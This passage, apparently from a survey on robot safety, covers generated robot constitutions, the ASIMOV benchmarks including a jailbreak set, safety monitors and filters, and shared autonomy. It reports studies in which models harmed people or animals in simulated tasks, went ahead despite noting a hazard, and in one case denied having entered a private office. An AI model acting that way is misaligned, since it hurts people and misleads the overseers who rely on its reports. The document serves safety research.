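The method starts with a harmless photograph from the camera of a robot or a person doing everyday tasks. A VLM proposes a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator makes the change. The VLM generates several contexts for the new picture. For each context, it writes desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions, along with rules that would prevent the undesirable ones. The contexts matter because cutting a table leg with a chainsaw may suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler.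 One such picture led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

Given a photograph of the tea table, the same process might add an open laptop to the scene and produce the rule "I should not carry liquids over electronics". No one would need to demonstrate the detour or spill anything first.

The process produces thousands of rules, many of which overlap or conflict. The most successful way of combining them goes through the list one rule at a time, adding each rule to the constitution only if it is not already covered and creates no ethical conflict. Sermanet and colleagues also had a language model summarise 765 rules by theme, which produced a 306-line constitution.

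To amend a rule, a language model invents a situation in which following the rule would be wrong, revises the rule to handle it, and repeats this until it finds no further problem. Asimov's first law forbids injuring a human, so a robot that followed it strictly might refuse to do life-saving surgery. Under the amended version, the robot should minimise harm. In the tea example, the rule about liquids would stop the arm from filling a coffee machine, and an amendment could exempt appliances made to hold water. After about ten rounds the rules become general but wordy, and the model can misjudge each exception they contain.

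Software applies a constitution by placing its rules before the instruction and asking the model whether the instruction violates them. In one example, the instruction was for a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model answered that this was a violation, cited the rule about fire hazards, and suggested turning off the stove first.

People can read and edit these rules, unlike the weights of a neural network. A factory might add a rule that the robot must freeze whenever anyone is near, while a hospital would need a robot that can keep working near people. If the parent and daughter agreed about the laptop, they could settle the question with a one-line rule.

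But a model can overlook or misapply a rule in its prompt, so the rule does not constrain the model as a filter constrains the motors. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate, protected "safety brain" that would check every instruction before it reached the robot's body. They did not build it, and they state that their constitutions are not for uses that require safety guarantees.

### The ASIMOV benchmark

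The process that generates the rules also generates test questions. Sermanet and colleagues collected these in the *ASIMOV benchmark*, which asks a model whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. The benchmark draws on several sources:

- Edited photographs of homes and offices, with the instructions that the VLM wrote for them.
- Photographs that people took and labelled so that the answer depends on the picture. "Place finger under this" is harmless or dangerous depending on what "this" is.
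- Hospital records of injuries. A language model rewrote cases from 2023, a year with 338,265 of them in the data, as situations with safer and riskier actions to choose from.
- Ethical dilemmas, some of them from science fiction.

The evaluation set has 2,273 instructions or actions in 310 situations, and people voted on 1,140 of them. The score is the share of the model's judgements that match the human ones. The best result with a generated constitution was 84.3%, higher than with no constitution or a human-written one. Amending one generated constitution raised its score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

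A score of 84.3% means that the model's answers differed from people's on about one instruction in six. The score counts rejecting a harmless request and accepting a dangerous one as equal errors, though the second could spill hot tea on someone. The rules and the questions also come largely from the same VLM, so a hazard that it fails to identify will be missing from both. Constitutions generated only from the edited photographs also improved scores on the injury questions, which are based on real accidents, and this partly answers the concern about missing hazards.

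Those scores are from early 2025, and both the models and the benchmark have changed since. Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-2.0, a second version of the benchmark, with *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), and IT Brief UK reported that the company considered Gemini Robotics ER 2 its safest robotics model on that version. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests the planning model's decisions instead of its opinions. For example, it measures whether the model refuses unsafe tool calls, recognises impossible tasks and asks for human help when it is uncertain.

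The newest version, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out in November 2026 and contains hundreds of harmful requests that look normal. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. The 99.5% is Argon's score, not that of Gemini Robotics 2.5, the VLA that came out on the same day.

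### Training the rules into the model

Developers can try to make the model itself prefer safe behaviour, without needing reminders. Ordinary VLA training is a poor start because it gives the model few, if any, examples of what to avoid. Sinha and colleagues note that robot datasets mostly contain successful runs by experts, and that collecting dangerous runs could put people at risk.

*Preference training* also uses bad runs. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, let a VLA attempt each task many times, score the attempts, and train the model to favour the higher-scoring ones. To produce the scores, a VLM divides the task into stages, such as grasping, carrying and placing, and a language model writes a cost function $C_i$ for each stage that reflects what the user cares about. The score of a run $\zeta$ is:

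$$R(\zeta) = \lambda_1 \log \pi(\zeta) + \lambda_2 \prod_i e^{-C_i} + \lambda_3 I(\zeta)$$

Here $\pi(\zeta)$ is the probability that the VLA gives to the run, $I(\zeta)$ is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise, and the $\lambda$s are weights. Training then takes pairs of a better run $\zeta_w$ and a worse run $\zeta_l$ and minimises:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(\zeta_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(\zeta_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta_l)}\right]\right)$$

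The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the earlier model, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as training makes the better run more likely, and the worse run less likely, than it was under the earlier model.

When Zhang and colleagues wrote the costs with safety in mind, the collision rate fell by 37.44%, but the method does not rule out bad runs. The score can also rank a dangerous success above a safe failure. Suppose $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are both 1 and the VLA assigns two runs equal probability. In one, the arm carries the tea over the laptop and delivers it, at a cost of 2, so the score is $e^{-2} + 1 \approx 1.14$. In the other, it goes round the laptop at no cost but stops short of the person, so the score is $1 + 0 = 1$. Training would favour carrying the tea over the laptop.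 If the language model had written no cost for laptops, both routes would have counted as equally safe.

Constrained learning avoids this trade-off, because a VLA trained this way could not make up for a collision by finishing the task. But it limits only the expected cost, so it still permits occasional violations, and the limit holds only in the kinds of situations that someone has measured.

There is little evidence yet that either kind of training makes VLAs safe. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* names limited evidence for safety at this stage as one of the main gaps in robot manipulation research. In Chang and colleagues' household scenes, a VLA called $\pi_{0.5}$ caused harm in 19.0% of hazardous episodes, and a version with safety training did so in 20.9%. Neither ever refused. Both failed at most of the tasks, so the comparison shows little about caution. A third version,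 which learned the tasks from demonstrations without hazards, became more capable and caused harm in 34.6% of episodes.

### Checking the plan with a monitor

A monitor is a separate program that checks the actions the planning model proposes and can block them. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes one called Safety Chip, which compares proposed actions with rules about their order, blocks any violation and prompts the planner to try again. Such a rule might require the stove to be off before the robot leaves the kitchen. *RoboSafe* (2025) likewise turns safety rules into logic that a computer can execute. It has run on real robot arms, but the paper leaves longer tasks and a wider range of robots to future work.

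Executable rules give an exact answer if their inputs are right. A program that checks "stove off before leaving" will apply the rule every time, but it depends on a camera and a model to detect whether the stove is off. Researchers can measure how many hazardous plans a monitor blocks and how many harmless ones it lets through. Good results on both measures do not guarantee that the monitor will detect new kinds of hazard, or that the robot's arm will move as the plan describes.

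Monitors may also be too slow for some hazards. Hansen and Xu tested how precisely Gemini Robotics ER 2 could find a critical moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. An arm moving at 1.0 m/s that stopped that late would travel almost a metre too far. A monitor is therefore better suited to the blanket, which takes time to catch fire, than to a mug that is about to tip.

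### Filtering with a learned model of outcomes

Unlike a plan monitor, a safety filter acts on movements, but it needs a state and a failure set. *Latent-space reachability*, a method from 2025, learns both from recordings. A neural network called a *world model* compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and learns to predict how these numbers change when the robot acts. A second network learns from labelled examples to give each latent state a margin, which is negative for failures such as spilled tea. The filter then computes a safety value function as before, using the learned margin and predictions instead of the geometry and physics.

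If a proposed swing of the mug would lead to a latent state with a negative safety value, the filter substitutes a gentler movement. Nobody has to write equations for sloshing liquid. Someone applies the rule in words earlier, when deciding which recordings count as failures.

Researchers can measure how well the learned margin matches the labels and how often the filter prevents a labelled failure in trials. The proof behind ordinary filters holds only for the learned model, which may differ from the real kitchen. A hot stove and a cold one can look the same to a camera, and they then have the same latent state. The margin is unreliable for failures unlike the labelled ones, and the predictions get worse in situations the recordings do not cover. A model that predicts a few seconds ahead will not foresee a blanket burning an hour later, so someone would have to label placing the blanket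 where it could burn as a failure.

A less ambitious design keeps the ordinary filter and uses a vision model only to identify unsafe regions. *Towards Agentic Robots* describes CORE, which infers these regions from camera images and then filters the control commands. Santos and colleagues' robot did something similar with spoken warnings. If the regions are identified correctly, the filter's usual guarantee applies, but this design can only express rules about where the robot may go.

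### When the reasoning and the motion disagree

All these uses of language work only if the model's knowledge of hazards affects how the robot moves, and often it does not. Chang and colleagues built 91 hazardous scenes in which a short instruction leads to harm, such as "close the microwave" while a cat sits in the path of the door. They asked twelve VLMs whether each instruction was risky to carry out, then had the same models control the robot. Ten of the twelve classified more than 87% of the instructions as risky, but only two refused in more than 70% of episodes. The table gives the results for five of the models. In the remaining episodes, the model failed to complete the task for another reason.

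| Model | Judged risky when asked | Refused when in control | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% |

Across all twelve models, harm was most common when only the picture revealed the danger, occurring in 49.7% of those episodes, compared with 25.2% when the words alone made the danger clear. Poisoning was the category with the highest rate of harm, at 61.1%. Placing a closed medicine bottle within a baby's reach looks harmless, and the models mentioned the hazard in only 7.8% of such episodes.

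In about half of the harmful episodes, the model did not mention the victim or the hazard in its written thoughts. In another 16.3%, it noted a danger and went ahead anyway. Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, put medicine next to a baby while "staying clear of the baby", a precaution against collision but not poisoning. These thoughts are imperfect evidence of what caused the movement, because the models wrote them after choosing their actions.

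Having the models reason before acting barely changed the rate of harm (41.0% with reasoning, 39.5% without). Reminding them that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced harm from 37.4% to 30.4%. The models seem to have the knowledge but often fail to use it during a task. This supports asking the safety question separately, as a monitor does. But the researchers asked that question only about hazardous instructions, so the high scores do not show how often a monitor would stop harmless ones.

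Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, found the same gap in five Claude models. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about six everyday situations, but much less often when they controlled a simulated robot in them. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers attribute much of the problem to models misunderstanding their surroundings. They designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the figures are not real-world rates.

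Tests on physical robots also found few refusals. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a benchmark in which three models controlled two-armed robots in five hazardous tasks. There were 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, and 20 of them came from one model on one task.

Both RoboHarm and the scenes of Chang and colleagues reward a model for refusing. The tea arm needs a different skill, because it should still bring the person the tea. A model that refused to carry a mug anywhere near a laptop would do well on such tests but fail to serve the tea.

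### Why aligning the model is not enough

*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2026) argues that robots need several layers of safeguards that take context into account. As Penn Engineering summarises the argument, a chatbot can treat some requests, such as those for bomb-building instructions, as dangerous everywhere, but a robot has to notice when its surroundings make a reasonable request dangerous. For example, it can pour hot water into a mug but not onto someone's hand. The article recommends clearer written rules for the model, safety checks at several stages of the robot's software, and training data that includes information about safety.

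The results on household hazards support this argument, since even the most cautious models caused harm in about a quarter of hazardous episodes. But several layers help only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the written rules, the monitor and the filter each miss one hazard in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same hazard once in 1,000 cases. If they all rely on one vision model that does not recognise the laptop, they fail together, and the rate is still one in ten.

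Google DeepMind's documents also recommend layers. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. The *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card*, for an earlier VLA that runs on the robot, recommends pairing the VLA with a reasoning model for semantic safety and with low-level controllers that prevent collisions and limit force. Those controllers depend on the hardware, so whoever builds the robot has to supply them.

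The planning model in the 2026 systems also monitors for people. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it resume work only once the area was clear. Google DeepMind wrote that the same feature in version 1.5 "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, which includes any setting where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably lead to death, injury or property damage. Using a robot arm to carry hot tea past a person and a laptop could well count as safety-critical work.

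## Staying safe around people whose goals the robot does not know

Suppose a visitor walks through the kitchen while the arm is carrying the mug. She has given the arm no instruction, demonstration or correction, so it doesn't know whether she is heading for the fridge, the door or a chair at the table. The arm must still avoid hitting her, but a safety filter can guarantee this only if she moves in a way its designer allowed for. If the designer allows for every movement she could make, the arm hardly moves while she is nearby, but ruling some out means the guarantee no longer holds if she makes one of them.

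Designers make one of four main assumptions about such a person, listed here from strongest to weakest:

- **Known goal:** the robot knows where she is going and expects her to go straight there.
- **Noisily rational choice:** she usually takes efficient steps towards a likely goal, but sometimes takes others.
- **Limited responsibility:** she may want anything and move in many ways, but she does something sensible, such as slowing down, when a collision threatens.
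- **Worst case:** she may do anything her body allows, including walking straight at the robot at top speed.

### Speed and separation monitoring

Factories often plan for the worst case. Under *speed and separation monitoring*, a robot slows down as people approach and stops before they can reach it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells where a laser scanner detects people in two fields around the robot. The robot slows steadily as someone crosses the outer field and stops when they enter the inner one.

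The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 gives the minimum distance as a sum, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* sets out:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here $S_h$ is how far the person can move before the robot has stopped, $S_r$ is how far the robot moves before it reacts, and $S_s$ is how far it moves while braking. $C$ allows for a hand or arm that reaches past the point of detection, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* writes the first three terms using the person's speed $v_h$, the robot's speed $v_r$, the reaction time $T_r$ and the stopping time $T_s$:

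$$S_h + S_r + S_s = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + \tfrac{1}{2} v_r T_s$$

Suppose the visitor approaches at 1.6 m/s and the arm moves towards her at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and then stops in 0.5 s. She covers 0.96 m in those 0.6 s. The arm covers 0.10 m before it reacts and 0.25 m while braking, or 0.35 m in all. They must therefore start at least 1.31 m apart, before any margins. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses margins of 8 cm for reach and 2 cm for each of two position errors, which would bring the distance to 1.43 m.

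The speed of 1.6 m/s comes from another standard, ISO 13855, which also sets 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. At 2.0 m/s the arm needs 1.55 m, but the person waiting for the tea sits much closer than that. The arm can still approach if it slows down. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the highest permitted speed at distance $d$ for a robot that brakes at rate $a$:

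$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT_r)^2 + 2a(d - C)} - aT_r - v_h$$

The table applies this to the tea arm, with $a$ = 2 m/s², a person moving at 1.6 m/s and no margin $C$.

| Distance to the person (m) | Highest speed towards them (m/s) |
|---|---|
| 1.31 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.16 | 0 |

The arm has to stop 16 cm from a person, because someone moving at that speed would reach it before it reacted. It could therefore put the mug on the table but not in anyone's hand. With the 25 cm margin that Parma and colleagues use, it would have to stop 41 cm away.

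This rule can waste a lot of time. Parma and colleagues simulated an arm that moved objects back and forth for 15,000 seconds while recorded people moved around it. Under the standard rule, the arm ran at 15% of its planned speed on average and finished 41 laps. With a barrier-function filter that took the person's measured acceleration into account, it finished 994. Part of the gain came from letting the arm swerve off its path, which the standard controller could not do. Swerving might make the arm hit a shelf or spill what it is carrying, so they also built a version that stays closer to the path. The loss of time can be much smaller. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a stop zone that grew and shrank with the robot's speed added 11% to production time.

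Even the worst case includes assumptions. *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms* states that its method assumes nobody moves faster than a set maximum, which was 2 m/s in the experiments. A child running at 3 m/s would cover 1.8 m before the tea arm stopped. The robot's own figures have to be worst cases too. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that reaction times must reflect the slowest run of the software and allow for hardware faults. For the tea arm, each extra 0.1 s of reaction time adds 0.26 m. A worst case is even harder to set for a walking robot, because how quickly it can stop depends on its balance and where it is in its stride. For this reason, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes its separation distance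 as a bound based on the slowest measured stop, and does not call it certified.

The rule also guarantees only that the robot will have stopped before contact, so the visitor could still walk into a stationary arm holding hot tea.

### Smaller bounds from recorded movement

People rarely lunge at a robot at 2 m/s, so instead of assuming that top speed, a designer can use a forecast based on how people have moved. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict the positions of a person's joints from camera images. They used conformal prediction, the method that set the alarm distances for the stop button, to draw a sphere around each predicted position. The spheres should contain the true position 99.99% of the time. The robot makes a movement only if it could stop without touching the space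 the person might occupy.

The median volume of these regions was 7.6 times smaller than that of regions based on the standard's top speed, but the true position fell outside them about 32 times as often. The researchers then replayed the failed forecasts at 265 billion random placements around a simulated robot. Four led to a dangerous contact, compared with none under the standard's model. From this they calculated, with 99.999% confidence, that dangerous failures would occur less than once in a million hours.

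The figure applies only if people are in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes per hour and move as they did in the test recordings, all of which came from one person. Thumm and colleagues also removed movements faster than 2 m/s from the test. They state that certification requires protection against hardware and software faults as well as a low failure rate.

### Safety modulo fault

A driverless car that planned for the worst case might never merge, because another driver could always drive into it. In *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021) instead assume that the other person tries to avoid a crash. They call the resulting guarantee *safety modulo fault*, meaning that the robot and the person will not collide as long as the person behaves as assumed.

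The person in their model follows a *maximin* rule, choosing the actions with the best worst-case result:

$$\max_{u_H}\ \min_{u_R \in \hat{\mathcal{U}}_R} J_H(u_H, u_R)$$

Here $J_H$ is the person's total reward, $u_H$ and $u_R$ are the actions of the person and the robot, and $\hat{\mathcal{U}}_R$ contains the robot actions that the person thinks possible. The robot does not need to know the person's goal. It relies on three assumptions:

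- A collision is infinitely bad for the person, so they avoid one if they can.
- The person allows for one particular cautious action by the robot, such as braking gently in a straight line.
- If no plan is certain to avoid a collision, the person takes some action from a known backup set, such as slowing down by at least a certain amount while steering either way.

The *shield* is a safety filter with braking as its backup manoeuvre. It allows an action only if braking afterwards would bring both parties to rest without a collision, whatever the person did within the backup set. To be safe, it overestimates the range of positions the person could reach.

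A robot that starts at rest in a safe position then never collides with anyone who fits the assumptions. While the person has a safe plan, the robot can brake without making that plan unsafe, because the plan already allows for braking. If the person has no safe plan, they take a backup action, and the shield has already checked that both can then come safely to rest.

Inala and colleagues tested the shield on simulated cars that merged, crossed an intersection or turned left across traffic. The car's own controller ignored people and drove to its goal as fast as it could. With simulated drivers, the shielded car had no collisions and was only slightly slower than the unshielded one. Then 18 people drove the other car with a keyboard, told to put safety first but to try to arrive before the robot. The shielded car had collisions with these drivers. It was somewhat less safe than an ordinary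 controller that assumed people would keep a constant velocity, but much faster. The researchers had made the shield as aggressive as they could while keeping the simulated drivers safe. Since the theorem rules out collisions with anyone who fits its assumptions, some of the real drivers presumably didn't fit them.

Suppose the tea arm's designer assumes that the visitor will slow down at 4 m/s² as soon as a collision threatens. She would then stop within 0.32 m, so a starting distance of 0.67 m would be enough instead of 1.31 m. But if she is looking at her phone and keeps walking, she collides with the arm after about 0.27 s, while it is still moving at 0.66 m/s.

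### Playing against the worst person

Christie and Losey (2025), in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games*, let the designer choose how much of the worst case to plan for. They treat the encounter as a *zero-sum game*, in which the robot tries to lower its cost $J$ and the person tries to raise it. The robot plans for the game's *upper value*:

$$\overline{V}(x) = \inf_{u} \sup_{w} J(x, u, w)$$

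The robot commits to its actions $u$, and the person then replies with the most damaging actions $w$. Suppose the arm can pass the visitor on her left or right, or wait. The penalty is 1 for passing, 3 for waiting and 10 for a collision. If she moved first, the arm could pass on the free side for a penalty of 1. Because the arm has to commit first, she could block whichever side it chose, so it waits, even if she is trying to keep out of its way, and the upper value is 3.

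Solving such games exactly is usually too slow, and took over an hour in a simulated driving task. Christie and Losey's method, MCLQ, starts by solving a simplified game with linear motion and quadratic costs. It then improves the solution by random search, alternately changing the person's actions to raise the cost and the robot's actions to lower it. A search of limited length can miss the most damaging actions, so the plan has no firm guarantee.

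The designer's choice enters as a number $\lambda$, which limits how far the person's actions $w$ may depart from a forecast $\hat w$:

$$\lVert \hat{w} - w \rVert^2 \le \lambda$$

When $\lambda$ is zero, the robot relies entirely on the forecast, and a very large $\lambda$ makes it plan for the full worst case. If the forecast predicts that the visitor will keep to the left and $\lambda$ is too small to allow for other movements, the arm passes on the right, with a penalty of 1. If she steps to the right instead, the penalty is 10. In simulations with up to ten people, a larger $\lambda$ produced fewer collisions but longer routes.

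In one study, 24 people walked around a room collecting blocks for a Lego tower while a real drone circled the room. The drone came within half a metre of them significantly less often with MCLQ than with an earlier method that relied on a simplified game. It completed about as many circuits, and participants rated it as safer and more attentive. Christie and Losey did not compare MCLQ with speed and separation monitoring.

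### Forecasts that widen when the person is surprising

Any fixed limit will be too wide for some people and too narrow for others. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, adjust the forecast to how well the person's movements fit the robot's model. They start from the usual formula for noisily rational choice:

$$P(u \mid x; \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{\tilde u} e^{\beta Q(x,\tilde u)}}$$

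$Q(x,u)$ measures how well action $u$ serves the person's supposed goal in state $x$. When $\beta$ is high, the person nearly always takes the most efficient step, and when it is zero, every step is equally likely. Other researchers read $\beta$ as a measure of how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues read it as the robot's confidence in its own model, and update the robot's belief $b$ about it after every step:

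$$b_{t+1}(\beta) \propto P(u_t \mid x_t; \beta)\, b_t(\beta)$$

Suppose the arm assumes the visitor is walking to the fridge. A step towards the fridge has $Q = 0$ and a sideways step towards the table has $Q = -1$. The arm considers two values of $\beta$, 10 and 0.05, and is 99% sure it is 10, so it gives a sideways step a probability of 0.5%. If she takes one, its belief in 10 drops to about 1%, and the probability of another sideways step rises to 48%. Fisac and colleagues' planner rejects any route with more than a 1% predicted chance of collision at some moment, so the arm would have entered the space on the table side of her before her step but not after it.

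The widening cannot protect her from the first surprise. If her first sideways step takes her into the arm, the forecast changes too late.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 16 people walking and simulated a drone flying among them. In one set-up, the walkers went around a coffee spill that the drone did not know about. When its confidence was fixed at a high value, the drone held its course and came dangerously close to them. With adjustable confidence, it almost always kept a safe distance and also arrived sooner. In another set-up, people walked to a place that was not on the drone's list of goals. Adjusting the confidence did not increase the drone's distance from people, but it saved several seconds. The walkers could not react to the simulated drone, so the tests did not show how people would behave around it.

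Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, added adjustable confidence to a safety filter for cars. In their model, drivers respond to one another, for example by making room for a merging car. While a driver acts as the model predicts, the filter ignores actions that are very unlikely under the model. When the driver stops acting that way, the filter again guards against everything the other car can physically do. The table shows the results at a simulated roundabout. The intervention rate is how often the filter took over from the robot's planner.

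| Filter | Intervention rate, driver fits model | Intervention rate, distracted driver | Collisions, distracted driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 23.3 | 42.1 | 0% |
| Model with adjustable confidence | 4.7 | 41.7 | 0% |
| Model trusted completely | not reported | 11.3 | 25% |

Most of the worst-case filter's interventions around cooperative drivers were therefore false alarms. With a distracted driver, the filter that relied on its model intervened much less often but failed to prevent a collision in a quarter of the encounters. These rates come from small samples, with 20 encounters for each result in the main comparison. Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 encounters from real traffic and found that human drivers often came closer to each other than even the adjustable filter would allow.

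Newer versions are faster. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), Lu, Bui and colleagues used a graphics processor to update the forecast 125 times a second for one person, and 11 times a second for five people in a real room. With several people present, the forecasts covered most of the free space and the robot became too cautious. The researchers then had it assume that anyone standing still would not set off quickly, which let the robot move but was a stronger assumption about people. They also saw near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to people not fitting the model. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) instead adjusts the filter's safety margin at every step, using a program that learns from simulated encounters how large the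 margin should be.

### Who bears the risk

Planning for the worst case mostly inconveniences the person who ordered the tea, because the arm moves very slowly or stops whenever someone is near. A stronger assumption about how the visitor will move gets the tea there sooner but puts her at risk. She gains nothing from the faster delivery, and probably doesn't know that the arm's plan depends on her slowing down.

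Some visitors are also at greater risk than others. Someone with good eyesight who is watching the arm will probably behave as the designer expects, but a toddler, a blind guest or someone carrying a large box may not. Forecasts based on recordings are likewise less reliable for people, such as wheelchair users, who move differently from those recorded.

Inala and colleagues write that "fault" in their guarantee does not mean the person is to blame, and that the designer is responsible for choosing reasonable assumptions. Fisac and colleagues make the robot responsible for keeping its distance, because the person expects the robot to avoid her. In both cases, the person bears the harm if the assumption is wrong.

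A designer can reduce the risk to a visitor by using the forecast of her movements only to plan the arm's route, and keeping a worst-case filter between the plan and the motors. If the forecast is that she will walk to the fridge, the arm carries the mug of tea round the other side of the table, where the filter rarely has to intervene. If she turns towards the table instead, the filter stops the arm and the tea arrives late. The arm would still have to move slowly over the last half metre to the person it is serving.

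## Combining a person's commands with the robot's, and overriding them

The person waiting for the tea can also steer the arm. Many assistive arms have a joystick, but using it to guide seven joints to a mug is slow and tiring. In *shared autonomy*, the person's commands and the robot's decisions jointly determine the motion, so the person can correct the arm throughout a delivery instead of only after it goes wrong. However, the robot has to guess what the person is trying to do, and it may change their commands.

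### The control loop

Many times a second, a shared-autonomy controller reads the person's command, infers their goal, chooses an action that would help, combines that action with the command, and moves the arm. Each round starts from the arm's new position. The specified objective is whatever goal the robot has inferred, so it can change several times during one delivery.

Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, review several ways to divide control. Person and robot can take turns, with control passing between them at set points in the task. They can also control different parts of the motion, so that the person positions the gripper while the robot handles its angle or the force of its grip. The third way is *blending*, which averages the two commands:

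$$a = \alpha\, a_R + (1-\alpha)\, a_H$$

Here $a_H$ is the person's command, $a_R$ is the robot's, and $\alpha$ is the robot's share of control, between 0 and 1. Some systems fix $\alpha$, while others raise it as the robot becomes more confident about the goal, or adjust it near obstacles. People who cannot use a joystick may control the arm with electrical signals from their muscles or brain. These signals are noisy and vary from day to day, which makes the goal harder to infer.

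### Inferring the goal, and what happens when it is not on the list

Most goal inference uses Bayes' rule. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, write the update for each candidate goal $\theta^{(i)}$ as:

$$w_{t+1}^{(i)} \propto P(a_H \mid s_t, \theta^{(i)})\; w_t^{(i)}$$

The weight $w^{(i)}$ is the probability that goal $i$ is the true one, and the weights always add up to 1. The likelihood $P$ depends on how closely the person's command points in the direction the robot would move for that goal:

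$$P(a_H \mid s, \theta) \propto \exp\left[\beta\left(\cos(a_H, a_R) + 1\right)\right]$$

The cosine is 1 when the two directions match, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. A larger $\beta$ makes the weights change faster.

Suppose the mug is straight ahead of the gripper, a sugar bowl is directly to its right, and the robot's list contains only these two goals, with equal weights. The table shows the probability the robot gives to the mug when $\beta$ is 1. In the last column, the person wants a phone that lies ahead and to the left.

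| Updates | Pushing straight ahead, for the mug | Pushing 45° left, for the phone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 80% |
| 2 | 88% | 94% |
| 3 | 95% | 99% |

When the person pushes left towards the phone, the robot becomes confident that they want the mug, and it does so faster than if they did want the mug. Pushing left fits the mug only moderately, but it fits the sugar bowl very badly, and the weights only compare the listed goals with each other. The arm then pulls towards the mug while the person pushes towards the phone.

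Fu and colleagues address this by letting the robot's list of possible goals change. They infer the person's goal with a *particle filter*, a standard method that tracks something hidden with a set of guesses, or particles, which it keeps reweighting and replacing. Here each particle is a possible goal. Earlier methods are the special case in which the robot makes its list once, at the start, and then only updates the weights.

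A language model proposes the goals. It receives a written description of the scene and a record of which goals the person has completed or rejected. After the person opens an oven, for example, it might add "put food in the oven". Several copies of the model make proposals in parallel, and the program groups the ones that mean the same thing. It stops when an estimate of how much of the range it has covered reaches 95%:

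$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of proposals so far and $f_1$ is the number of goals that have come up only once. If there is one such goal in 20 proposals, the estimate is 95%. The program drops these one-off goals and weights the others by how often they came up. If the phone were on the list with the same weight as the other goals, the robot in the example would need five updates to assign it a probability of 80%.

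The person also gets full control if their command points more than 90° away from the action for every listed goal, and the language model takes the mismatch into account in its next proposals. This rule would not have caught the error over the phone, because the push was only 45° away from the mug. The robot's small share limits the damage in that case, since it is zero until one goal passes 80% and only 0.1 after that. The person always controls the gripper's opening and closing.

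Fu and colleagues had twelve people use a joystick to do household tasks, such as opening a cabinet, with a real robot arm. They compared their new method with direct control and with two recent assistants, SAPS and CASPER. SAPS blends the person's commands with those of a pretrained vision-language-action model, while CASPER guesses the goal and then carries out the whole task. For one set of tasks, the new method began with no stored skills, so each person had to steer through the first attempt. The method learned from that attempt, and by the third everyone succeeded, compared with about 67% for SAPS. Success rates and completion times were similar to those with direct control, but people spent less of the time steering. Eleven of the twelve preferred the new method. Some said that SAPS "often resisted their inputs" and that CASPER kept interrupting with the wrong goal.

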